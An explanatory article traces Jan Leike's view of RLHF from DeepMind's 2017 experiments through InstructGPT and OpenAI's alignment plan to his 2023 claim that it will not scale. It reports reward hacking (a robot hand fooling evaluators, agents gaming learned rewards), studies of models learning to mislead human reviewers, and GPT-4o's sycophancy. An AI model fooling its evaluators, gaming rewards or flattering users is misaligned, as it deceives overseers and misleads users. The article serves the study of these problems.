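# How Jan Leike's view of RLHF developed, from alignment method to a method that will not scale

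## What RLHF is, and what Leike claimed for it at DeepMind, 2017 to 2020

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Companies use RLHF to make chatbots such as ChatGPT answer the way users want. The method comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend.

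Jan Leike is a machine learning researcher who helped to develop RLHF at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He wrote his doctorate under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that no computer could run, and by 2019 he led DeepMind's agent alignment team. In 2021 he became head of alignment at OpenAI, where his team worked on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF. In 2023 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that RLHF, which he had helped to invent and put to commercial use, would not scale.

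### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks outside games have no score, and a convenient substitute can reward the wrong behavior. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike gave the example of a boat-racing agent at OpenAI that earned points for hitting buoys along the course. It found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race.

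RLHF replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. The model being trained, called the policy, produces some behavior, and a person picks the better of two samples. Engineers train a separate neural network, the reward model, on all the choices collected so far. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise its score from the reward model. People compare new samples from the updated policy, and the process repeats.

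Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. If the model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, the rule is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent probability that the person chooses A. A difference of 1 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores much further than an expected one. The formula uses only the difference between scores, much as chess ratings predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

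The reward model is trained to predict which option a person chooses, whether or not that choice is right. Random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but the model cannot distinguish a mistake that people make consistently from a preference.

### The experiments of 2017

In June 2017 a joint team from DeepMind and OpenAI showed that the loop could work with modern neural networks (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agents learned only from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long, without seeing the built-in reward, which the team used to measure their performance. Most of the human judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

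On the robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied more. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat the standard algorithm the team used, because the judges rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car, and an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes one. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. No task took more than about five hours of human time. The team made only one run per task with real human judges, so small differences between the results from human feedback and the true reward mean little.

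The ultimate purpose was to teach behavior for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the result was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

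Leike's claims at the time were modest. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), described "critical first steps" toward systems that non-experts could teach to solve a variety of problems with a manageable amount of feedback. A person had to review only about 0.1 percent of the agent's behavior (the accompanying paper says "less than 1%"). Even so, that could mean several thousand pairs of clips, which Leike, Martic and Legg thought too many for real-world use. They also reported that the system failed outright on Qbert and Breakout, although the paper records substantial improvement on Breakout with simulated feedback. In 2017, the question of scaling was mostly about how much human labor the method would need.

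Two of the failures matter more for what came later. The first happened in Pong when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and batted the ball back and forth in endless rallies. The reward model had no feedback on the situations the agent reached, and scored them too highly. More comparisons fix this kind of failure, because a person who sees such a rally can rate it lower.

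The other involved a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it fooled the human evaluators by placing its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The reward model had accurately learned what the evaluators preferred, and the policy had satisfied that preference. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The team solved the problem without changing the algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. In its announcement, OpenAI concluded more generally that the method can do no better than the evaluator's sense of which behavior looks right.

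In December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike recalled that when he started working on RLHF he thought it "reasonably likely that it wouldn't really work". He had in mind generative adversarial networks, image generators that train two neural networks against each other, which took many researchers several years to stabilize. He credited much of the Atari results to the tuning instincts of Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Leike was writing more than five years later, in a post arguing for optimism, where an early doubt makes the later success look better. His doubt was also about engineering, specifically whether the training would run at all, and not about whether people could judge the results.

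Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, says he did have that matter in mind. In 2023 he wrote that he had expected simple forms of training on human evaluations to run into difficulties and perhaps prove unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. He already had more elaborate remedies in mind, but they also depended on learning from expensive human judgments, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical. He says he built the basic version to make work on the remedies possible and to give others a reason to take up that work. Christiano was answering critics who thought RLHF had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe, and he spoke only for himself, but his account fits what Leike published the year after the experiments.

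### The agenda of 2018

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research program. They called it reward modeling, which means learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. They wanted to create agents that behave as the user intends. They considered only the case of one agent and one user, and left aside the question of whose preferences should count.

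Leike and his coauthors still hoped that one well-learned reward function would deal with a range of hazards that researchers had been studying separately, including agents that interfere with their off switch, cause needless side effects or cheat when unsupervised. They argued that such a function exists if aligned behavior is possible at all, because a function that rewards only aligned behavior makes every optimal policy aligned. They acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee that a reward model can learn the function from a practical amount of data, and most of the paper is about that difficulty.

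The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike liked to illustrate the second assumption with a backflip, which he could recognize on video but not perform. But checking a bare yes-or-no answer, for example, may be as hard as working it out, although Leike and his coauthors thought checking would again be easier if the user also asked for an explanation.

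They listed five obstacles to scaling:

- People may not be able to supply enough feedback at a realistic cost.
- The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data.
- The agent may exploit loopholes in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking.
- Some outcomes are so costly that the agent must never try them, even once, in order to learn that they are bad.
- An agent may fail to learn the right behavior even from a correct reward.

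Leike and his co-authors already had evidence of reward hacking. In an earlier Atari experiment, researchers had frozen a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its true game score collapsed. Leike described a similar case in the 2019 interview. In the game Hero, where shooting spiders earns points, an agent learned to stand close to a spider, start firing and then turn away. The reward model gave a reward each time, as if the shot were about to hit, but the spider survived and the agent could repeat the trick. The learned reward generally tracked the true score well in Hero, so good average accuracy did not stop an agent from finding and exploiting exceptions. Leike and his co-authors called the question of whether better reward models could overcome such gaming in practice "possibly the greatest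 weakness of reward modeling".

The paper's first requirement for any solution was that it keep working for agents with superhuman performance across many domains. A method that failed to scale along with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap". This standard applied to all alignment methods, and Leike and his coauthors hoped that reward modeling would meet it. They stressed that success was not guaranteed and that the paper should not be read as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

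### When people cannot judge the result

Plain reward modeling could not meet that standard, because people cannot evaluate some outcomes by looking at them. The paper's examples include machine code, a corporate network, the internal activations of a neural network and the long-run effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. According to the paper, such tasks "cannot be solved with reward modeling by unaided humans".

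Their answer was recursive reward modeling, in which an agent trained on an easier task helps a person judge the work of a second agent on a harder one. The second agent can then help the person judge a third agent's work on a still harder task, and so on.

Leike gave a short example in the forum discussion under *New safety research agenda* (2018), Vika's post introducing the paper. One agent proposes a plan, and another names the largest weakness in it. A human decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. Suppose the plan is several hundred pages long and describes how to move a hospital's records to a new computer system. The manager approving it would probably miss a flaw on page 212. If the critic points out that the plan on that page takes the old system offline before anyone has tested the backup, she has only one page to check. Her verdict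 on the objection is then used to train the critic, and her verdict on the plan is used to train the planner.

In logical notation, let φ(x, y) be true if plan x passes when the human considers weakness y. The planner looks for a plan that passes whichever weakness the human considers, written ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) (there is an x such that for all y the plan passes). The critic looks for a y that makes the plan fail. In ordinary reward modeling, the human judges the plan without help, which is written ∃x φ(x). Each further level of assistance adds another "for all" or "there is". Logicians can write nearly any mathematical statement as a finite chain of these, so Leike and colleagues took the analogy as a sign that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks. Christiano, in the same discussion, called the analogy loose because real training does not find the best possible move at each step.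 For example, if the critic overlooks the worst flaw, the hospital manager approves a bad plan with more confidence than before.

The scheme had other unsolved problems. The people dividing up an evaluation must leave nothing out, since the agent may push any aspect they forget in an arbitrary direction. A helper's mistakes might also grow from one level to the next. Leike and his co-authors thought that if some way of training kept these mistakes within bounds, one could argue for the alignment of the whole hierarchy step by step, as in a proof by induction. A year later Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team had not done much work on this question and that the recursive part was "basically only in the idea stage". It was hard to test, because a suitable task had to be too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the AI of 2019. He doubted that the approach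 suited fields such as moral philosophy, which have few hard facts to base a training signal on. Yet he answered "That's the claim" when the interviewer asked whether the approach would, once other problems were solved, give a system that stays aligned up to superintelligence and beyond.

The researcher Wei Dai raised a more basic worry in the 2018 discussion. He argued that human judgment is itself dependable only in familiar conditions, and that a very capable AI might change a user's surroundings so much that the user's judgment was no longer dependable. Leike agreed that this was "an obviously important problem" but said it was outside the paper's scope.

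Most of what Leike would say against RLHF in 2023 was in print by the end of 2018. His later argument is that people will be unable to evaluate what more capable systems do, and the agenda explicitly states that limit for unaided humans. A case of evaluators being fooled had been published even earlier. But in 2018 he treated the limit as one more technical problem within reward modeling and proposed a solution, and he and his co-authors saw "substantial reason for optimism". Their reasoning also went beyond their evidence, nearly all of which came from games and simulated robots, where a person watching the screen could usually see whether the agent had done what was asked.

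## InstructGPT and the plan that began with RLHF, 2021 to 2022

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. A model trained this way continues a text plausibly, which is often not what the user wants. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Leike led the team with Ryan Lowe.

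OpenAI had already used RLHF to train models that summarize text. Leike later called that work the first convincing proof that RLHF works on language models and on goals that are "fuzzy and somewhat ambiguous". Ouyang and colleagues described their project as a direct application of RLHF to a much broader range of language tasks.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments after OpenAI tested how well they recognized harmful or sensitive answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and more than 96 percent were in English.

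Training had three stages. First, the contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a quick way to collect them. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the same rule as in 2017. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning raised the scores its answers received from the reward model.

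That score had a penalty built in. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy received

r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the first-stage model would give it. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting toward strange answers that the reward model scores too highly because nobody has judged anything like them, but it does not correct errors in the human judgments.

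Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid methods with a high tax. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word training into the third stage.

### The result and its limits

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples, so good prompting could provide part of the gain without further training. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data,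 preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased. People preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model about a hundred times its size, but it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

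InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had caused this kind of hedging. They had told contractors to reward humility, so the contractors may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favor them too.

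The team thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it would follow harmful instructions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and the team did not claim that contractors, researchers or OpenAI's customers were the right people to set the model's preferences. They wrote that their work on current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but that RLHF was "an important building block" in several proposals for aligning those systems.

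In December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the effective gain of more than 100 times in model size "absolutely wild" and said that a gain of five times would already have amazed him. By his count, training took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, with each episode being one answer to one prompt. (He was probably counting each ranking as one comparison, since 33,000 rankings contain at least 200,000 pairs.) He noted that the episodes were few enough for people to have judged every one by hand. The final training run used less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

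Leike concluded that language models were already capable of much good behavior that modest training could bring out. But he cautioned that because AI systems were not yet smarter than people, researchers were "not facing the real problems yet". He also saw a limit to the human ratings that had guided work on InstructGPT and ChatGPT: "At some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators".

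### RLHF's place in the plan

Leike had been writing about that point since March 2022, the month of the InstructGPT paper, when he began a series of posts on the approach he favored. In the first, he argued for recursive reward modeling, his 2018 scheme for AI-assisted evaluation, as a way to scale RLHF to tasks that people find hard to judge. In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), he defined the "hard problem of alignment" as aligning systems on such tasks. He argued that models can take on harder and harder work while the range of tasks that people understand stays the same. RLHF does not apply to the hard tasks, because people cannot check everything and the system might try to fool them without their noticing.

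OpenAI adopted this view in August. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out a plan with three parts:

1. Train AI systems with human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

RLHF was the first part of the plan and OpenAI's main technique for aligning the models it was selling. Leike and his coauthors did not expect it to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They said it had "a fundamental limitation" because it assumed that people can accurately evaluate what the system does. People would struggle to find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper, and a model might learn to tell them what they wanted to hear. In the second part of the plan, AI assistants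 would help people give better feedback, so RLHF would remain in use at every level.

The third part was the most ambitious. Leike had proposed it in March as a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing a business term for the simplest useful version of a product. He recalled in December that until the rise of large language models, he had pictured a solution to the whole problem. Now he thought it would be enough to build an automated alignment researcher, a system that could make progress on alignment faster than people and help align its successors.

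Such a system could be easier to align than a general-purpose one. It would need little knowledge of biology or human society, no internet connection and no long-term goals of its own. It could even hide some of what it knew, if people had other ways to find the flaws in its proposals. But its research would shape the next generation of AI, giving a misaligned system a route to power, so Leike wanted people to examine the work more strictly than usual. OpenAI also admitted that even the least capable system that could help might be too dangerous to use without better alignment.

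### Why evaluation might be easier than generation

People can supervise an automated researcher only if judging its work takes them much less effort than doing it would. Leike argued in December that most tasks are much easier to judge than to do. Checking a solution to a logic puzzle is easier than finding one. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in, and a buyer can compare two phones without knowing how to build either. Companies assess their employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

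His example from research was NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept it. Leike thought this impressive, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 63 percent of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers may share blind spots. Leike claimed only that the example was evidence about writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

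He also gave exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but showing that a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Nutritional supplements are an example of how a market can fail when buyers have no laboratory to test what they are taking.

His main caveat concerned work designed to deceive. An AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers could not run suspicious code to see what it does, rewriting it from scratch could also be easier than finding the flaw. Most of Leike's examples involve no such opponent. They support the principle for honest work, but the case for applying it to a possibly deceptive researcher depended much more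 on whether AI assistance could help people catch what they would otherwise miss.

### The experiment with AI critics

OpenAI had begun to test such assistance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh, Leike and colleagues trained a model both to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

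The experimenters asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

To check whether contractors with AI help were simply accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Contractors found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent with help. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it. This is good evidence that the AI critic helped people find real flaws, although they still missed more than half of the planted ones when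 they used it.

The task was also easy. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), Leike and his coauthors noted that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. The model had learned by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning to make its summaries more convincing. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether larger models would still get better at criticizing themselves if they learned to write both summaries and criticisms through such reinforcement learning.

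Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to detect a flaw in a summary with its ability to describe the flaw in words that a person could check. A model might correctly mark the summary of the video game story as flawed but fail to mention the game. The models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. Saunders and colleagues inferred that even large models left relevant knowledge out of their criticisms.

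Leike read the same result more hopefully in December. He called the gap "surprisingly small" and said his team had since failed to find a clear example of such a gap in toy tasks or in code, though he worried that the gap did not shrink. The experiment had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He allowed that careless contractors might be part of the explanation, since they would make a mediocre assistant look useful.

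A large gap would matter most for systems that know more than people do. For example, a model might reliably identify a number as prime and write code that depends on this, but be unable to prove it. An AI critic could point out the missing proof, and Leike thought people should then throw the code away, even if it was correct. Losing some useful work this way would be less of a problem for an automated alignment researcher than for a commercial product.

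### Could RLHF be enough for the first automated researcher?

In March, Leike had claimed that RLHF and recursive reward modeling might be enough to align a first automated researcher, provided that the model was capable enough and that people could recognize a good alignment proposal, possibly with help from trusted AI.

In the forum discussion of the idea, Leike separated a strong version of the condition from a weak one. In the strong version, people can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. RLHF should then be sufficient in principle. Rejecting good proposals does less harm than accepting bad ones, because the system can always produce more. If ten of 1,000 proposals are good, a reviewer who approves only one of the ten has still made progress. A reviewer who approves all ten and 2 percent of the bad ones has approved about 20 bad proposals,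 which is two thirds of everything approved. Leike thought the strong version "unlikely to be true", though he was not certain that it would fail for the first useful systems.

Critics in the discussion thought the problem was worse than occasional error, because training a system on reviewers' approval rewards any proposal that wins approval, including one that fools them. One commenter supposed that 2^200 possible texts would strike a reviewer as promising but only 2^100 of them would work. Picking at random among the promising texts would almost never produce a working proposal, and selecting harder for promise would not help. Another participant objected that the same argument would also apply to human researchers' proposals, yet human researchers produce some good work. How many bad proposals get through review depends on how carefully people check them and what help they have.

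Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell proposals that only look good from those that are good. He relied instead on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was "pretty optimistic" that this would be enough to supervise even superhuman alignment research. His evidence in 2022 was the experiment with summaries, where neither the summarizer nor the critic had been under any pressure to deceive.

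He also argued that if nobody could evaluate alignment proposals, good ideas from human researchers would fail to win acceptance too. The critics had a strong answer, which was that people are often too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Reviewers of human research rely partly on the author's good faith, since a human's mistakes are likely to be honest, but they could not assume good faith in a system trained to win their approval.

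Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who had long warned about advanced AI, rejected the general strategy, which they described as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". But they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan and challenged other laboratories to do the same, in a post that their colleague Rob wrote for them. Other critics feared that companies would use automated researchers mainly to make AI more powerful. Leike replied that someone would automate machine learning research anyway, and that automation would let a laboratory move computing power to alignment whenever its methods fell short. However, a company racing its competitors might still choose not to do so.

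Another way around the limits of human judgment was to train a model on tasks that people can evaluate and hope that it behaves equally well on the rest. InstructGPT offered some encouragement, because it could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code although its training had included very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues called this an important property because people cannot supervise every task. Leike was also impressed by this generalization, but in December he warned against depending on it without a much better reason than that it seemed to work. A reward model already generalizes from answers that people have judged to other answers, but both sets come from the same mix of tasks, and people can keep checking samples. Leike wanted highly capable systems to always face some chance of supervision, even after release. He wrote that developers who stopped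 evaluating and relied mainly on generalization would be "flying blind" and might not learn that it had failed until it was far too late.

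## Why Leike said RLHF will not scale, 2023

In early 2023 Leike began telling audiences where he expected RLHF to stop working. In a workshop talk on February 26, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he graphed the mismatch he had described in 2022, in which AI's tasks get harder and pass a fixed limit on what people can reliably evaluate. He said "RLHF will start failing" around that limit. He gave no date, but his example of a task beyond the limit was writing an entire codebase.

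In OpenAI's public announcement of July 5, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that current alignment techniques, such as RLHF, "will not scale to superintelligence". About two weeks later Leike told 80,000 Hours, "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research, he called this a widely shared belief.

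The announcement was about superintelligence, but on AXRP Leike said he expected RLHF to run into trouble earlier, with an automated alignment researcher. Such a system might do the work of millions of people, and nobody could check all of it in detail. This was a forecast, since he thought people could still mostly judge the output of ChatGPT in 2023.

### The argument

Leike's reasoning rests on three premises:

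1. The reward in RLHF is a prediction of human judgment.
2. Human judgment gets less accurate as tasks get harder, and AI progress brings harder tasks.
3. Training raises the reward by any means that work, including errors that people miss.

If all three hold, a model can keep getting better at winning approval after its work has stopped improving. Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF trains a system to avoid "the kind of mistakes that humans would find". Developers want it to avoid all mistakes, or at least those it can identify. Both goals fit the training data equally well, because the data contains no penalty for an error that nobody noticed.

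Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes programs with ten bugs per 1,000 lines and a reviewer has one day to check each program. Training then removes every bug the reviewer would catch.

| Length of program | Bugs before training | Share the reviewer misses | Bugs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10,000 lines | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 100,000 lines | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |

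The reviewer finds nothing wrong with any of the three trained programs, and each earns full marks. In the longest one, the model could have earned the same marks by disguising the 100 bugs the reviewer previously caught, which would leave all 1,000 in place.

More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. Ten people who each miss 90 percent of the bugs would together miss about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). But if the same 90 percent are too subtle for all of them, ten reviewers do no better than one.

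Leike also argued that rewarding a false statement because it sounds true teaches the model to make things up. He added that a person who knows little biology can't reliably reward a correct answer about it, so the model may learn to leave out correct information it has. Since a model's knowledge rarely matches its evaluator's exactly, he found it "kind of crazy that RLHF works as well as it does".

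The argument does not apply where the result does not depend on human opinion. At the February workshop, Leike gave the example of chess, where anyone can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy, and reinforcement learning can use the result as its reward.

### Which faults better feedback could fix

That July, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorted the method's known problems into two groups. It called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that was no longer RLHF. The paper acknowledged that the boundary between the two groups was not sharp.

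Evaluators' mistakes are tractable when they come from carelessness, fatigue or time pressure, or from missing information that someone could supply, as with the 2017 robot hand that only seemed to grasp objects. But Casper and colleagues considered it a fundamental problem that people judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time, and that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve of.

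As evidence of poor judgment, they cited the summarization work by Saunders and colleagues, in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in the model's summaries. This shows that human feedback can be unreliable even on a fairly easy task, but it doesn't measure how fast judgment declines as tasks get harder. The decline had not yet reached everyday chatbot use by July 20, 2024, when Leike said in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people could usually still tell whether answers from ChatGPT or Claude were good.

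Casper and colleagues also listed fundamental problems that would remain even if human judgment were perfect. A reward model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels, and even when the rewards are correct, the policy trained on them can learn the wrong goal. Leike's argument does not depend on these problems, although OpenAI warned in a footnote to its announcement that models might generalize badly after release, or learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

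### Does training exploit what people miss?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers and asked people to judge the output from before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

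For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate experiments. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. The programming task had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule was meant to approximate human evaluators, who had mostly written simple tests in a pilot study. It agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

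RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers to reading questions before RLHF with the general reward model and 70 percent after it. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 30 to 48 percent.

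The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were more tangled in structure and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

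Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found problems that undercut what had looked like strong support for Leike's third premise. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

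They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but increased from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF. They blamed the original result on the missing text. But when they left that text out again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. So the original result must have depended partly on the older model or the way it answered.

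Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies also cut long texts short in training, and that real evaluators have no time to check a long article for every answer. The second point is close to Leike's concern, but he was worried about a model that knows more than its evaluator, and the model in the reading task mostly had no way of knowing the right answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a model that could answer correctly would learn to be persuasive instead.

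The programming result is better evidence. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations, and they accepted that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

A cruder version of the problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small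 trial had liked the update, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. The episode shows that training on approval can produce behavior that developers do not want. But people recognized the flattery within days, and Leike was worried about faults that they would not recognize at all.

### Could a model learn the right lesson anyway?

A model trained on imperfect judgments does not necessarily learn their errors. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for 80,000 Hours, imagined trainers who catch a model lying nine times out of ten and reward the tenth lie by accident. Most people raised that way would develop a general dislike of lying. A model might too, or it might learn to lie only when it can get away with it. Leike answered that nobody knew which would happen and that researchers should find out by experiment.

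In July 2024 Leike described the most hopeful version as the "RLHF YOLO story" (for "you only live once"), in which developers collect a lot of human feedback and hope for the best. He said this might work if the model had deeply understood human values from a few preferences. He was skeptical but wanted to see it tested.

Existing models gave mixed evidence on whether trained behavior carries over to new situations. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions had carried over from English to other languages, though it sometimes answered a German request in English. ChatGPT had learned to refuse to help with crimes, but users could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike could not explain why the first behavior had carried over and the second had not.

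He had also reconsidered his 2022 warning against relying on generalization that nobody understood. By July 2023 a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns was studying whether such generalization could be understood and improved. In one design, researchers trained a large model only on questions that a small model got right, then tested it on the rest. In another, they trained the large model on all the small model's answers, including the mistakes. The small model stood in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do.

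### What Superalignment proposed instead

OpenAI gave Superalignment, the project that Leike and Sutskever led, four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It promised the project 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. Leike explained that this included chips on order, and that other teams might use much of it to scale up methods that worked. The new team had about 20 people.

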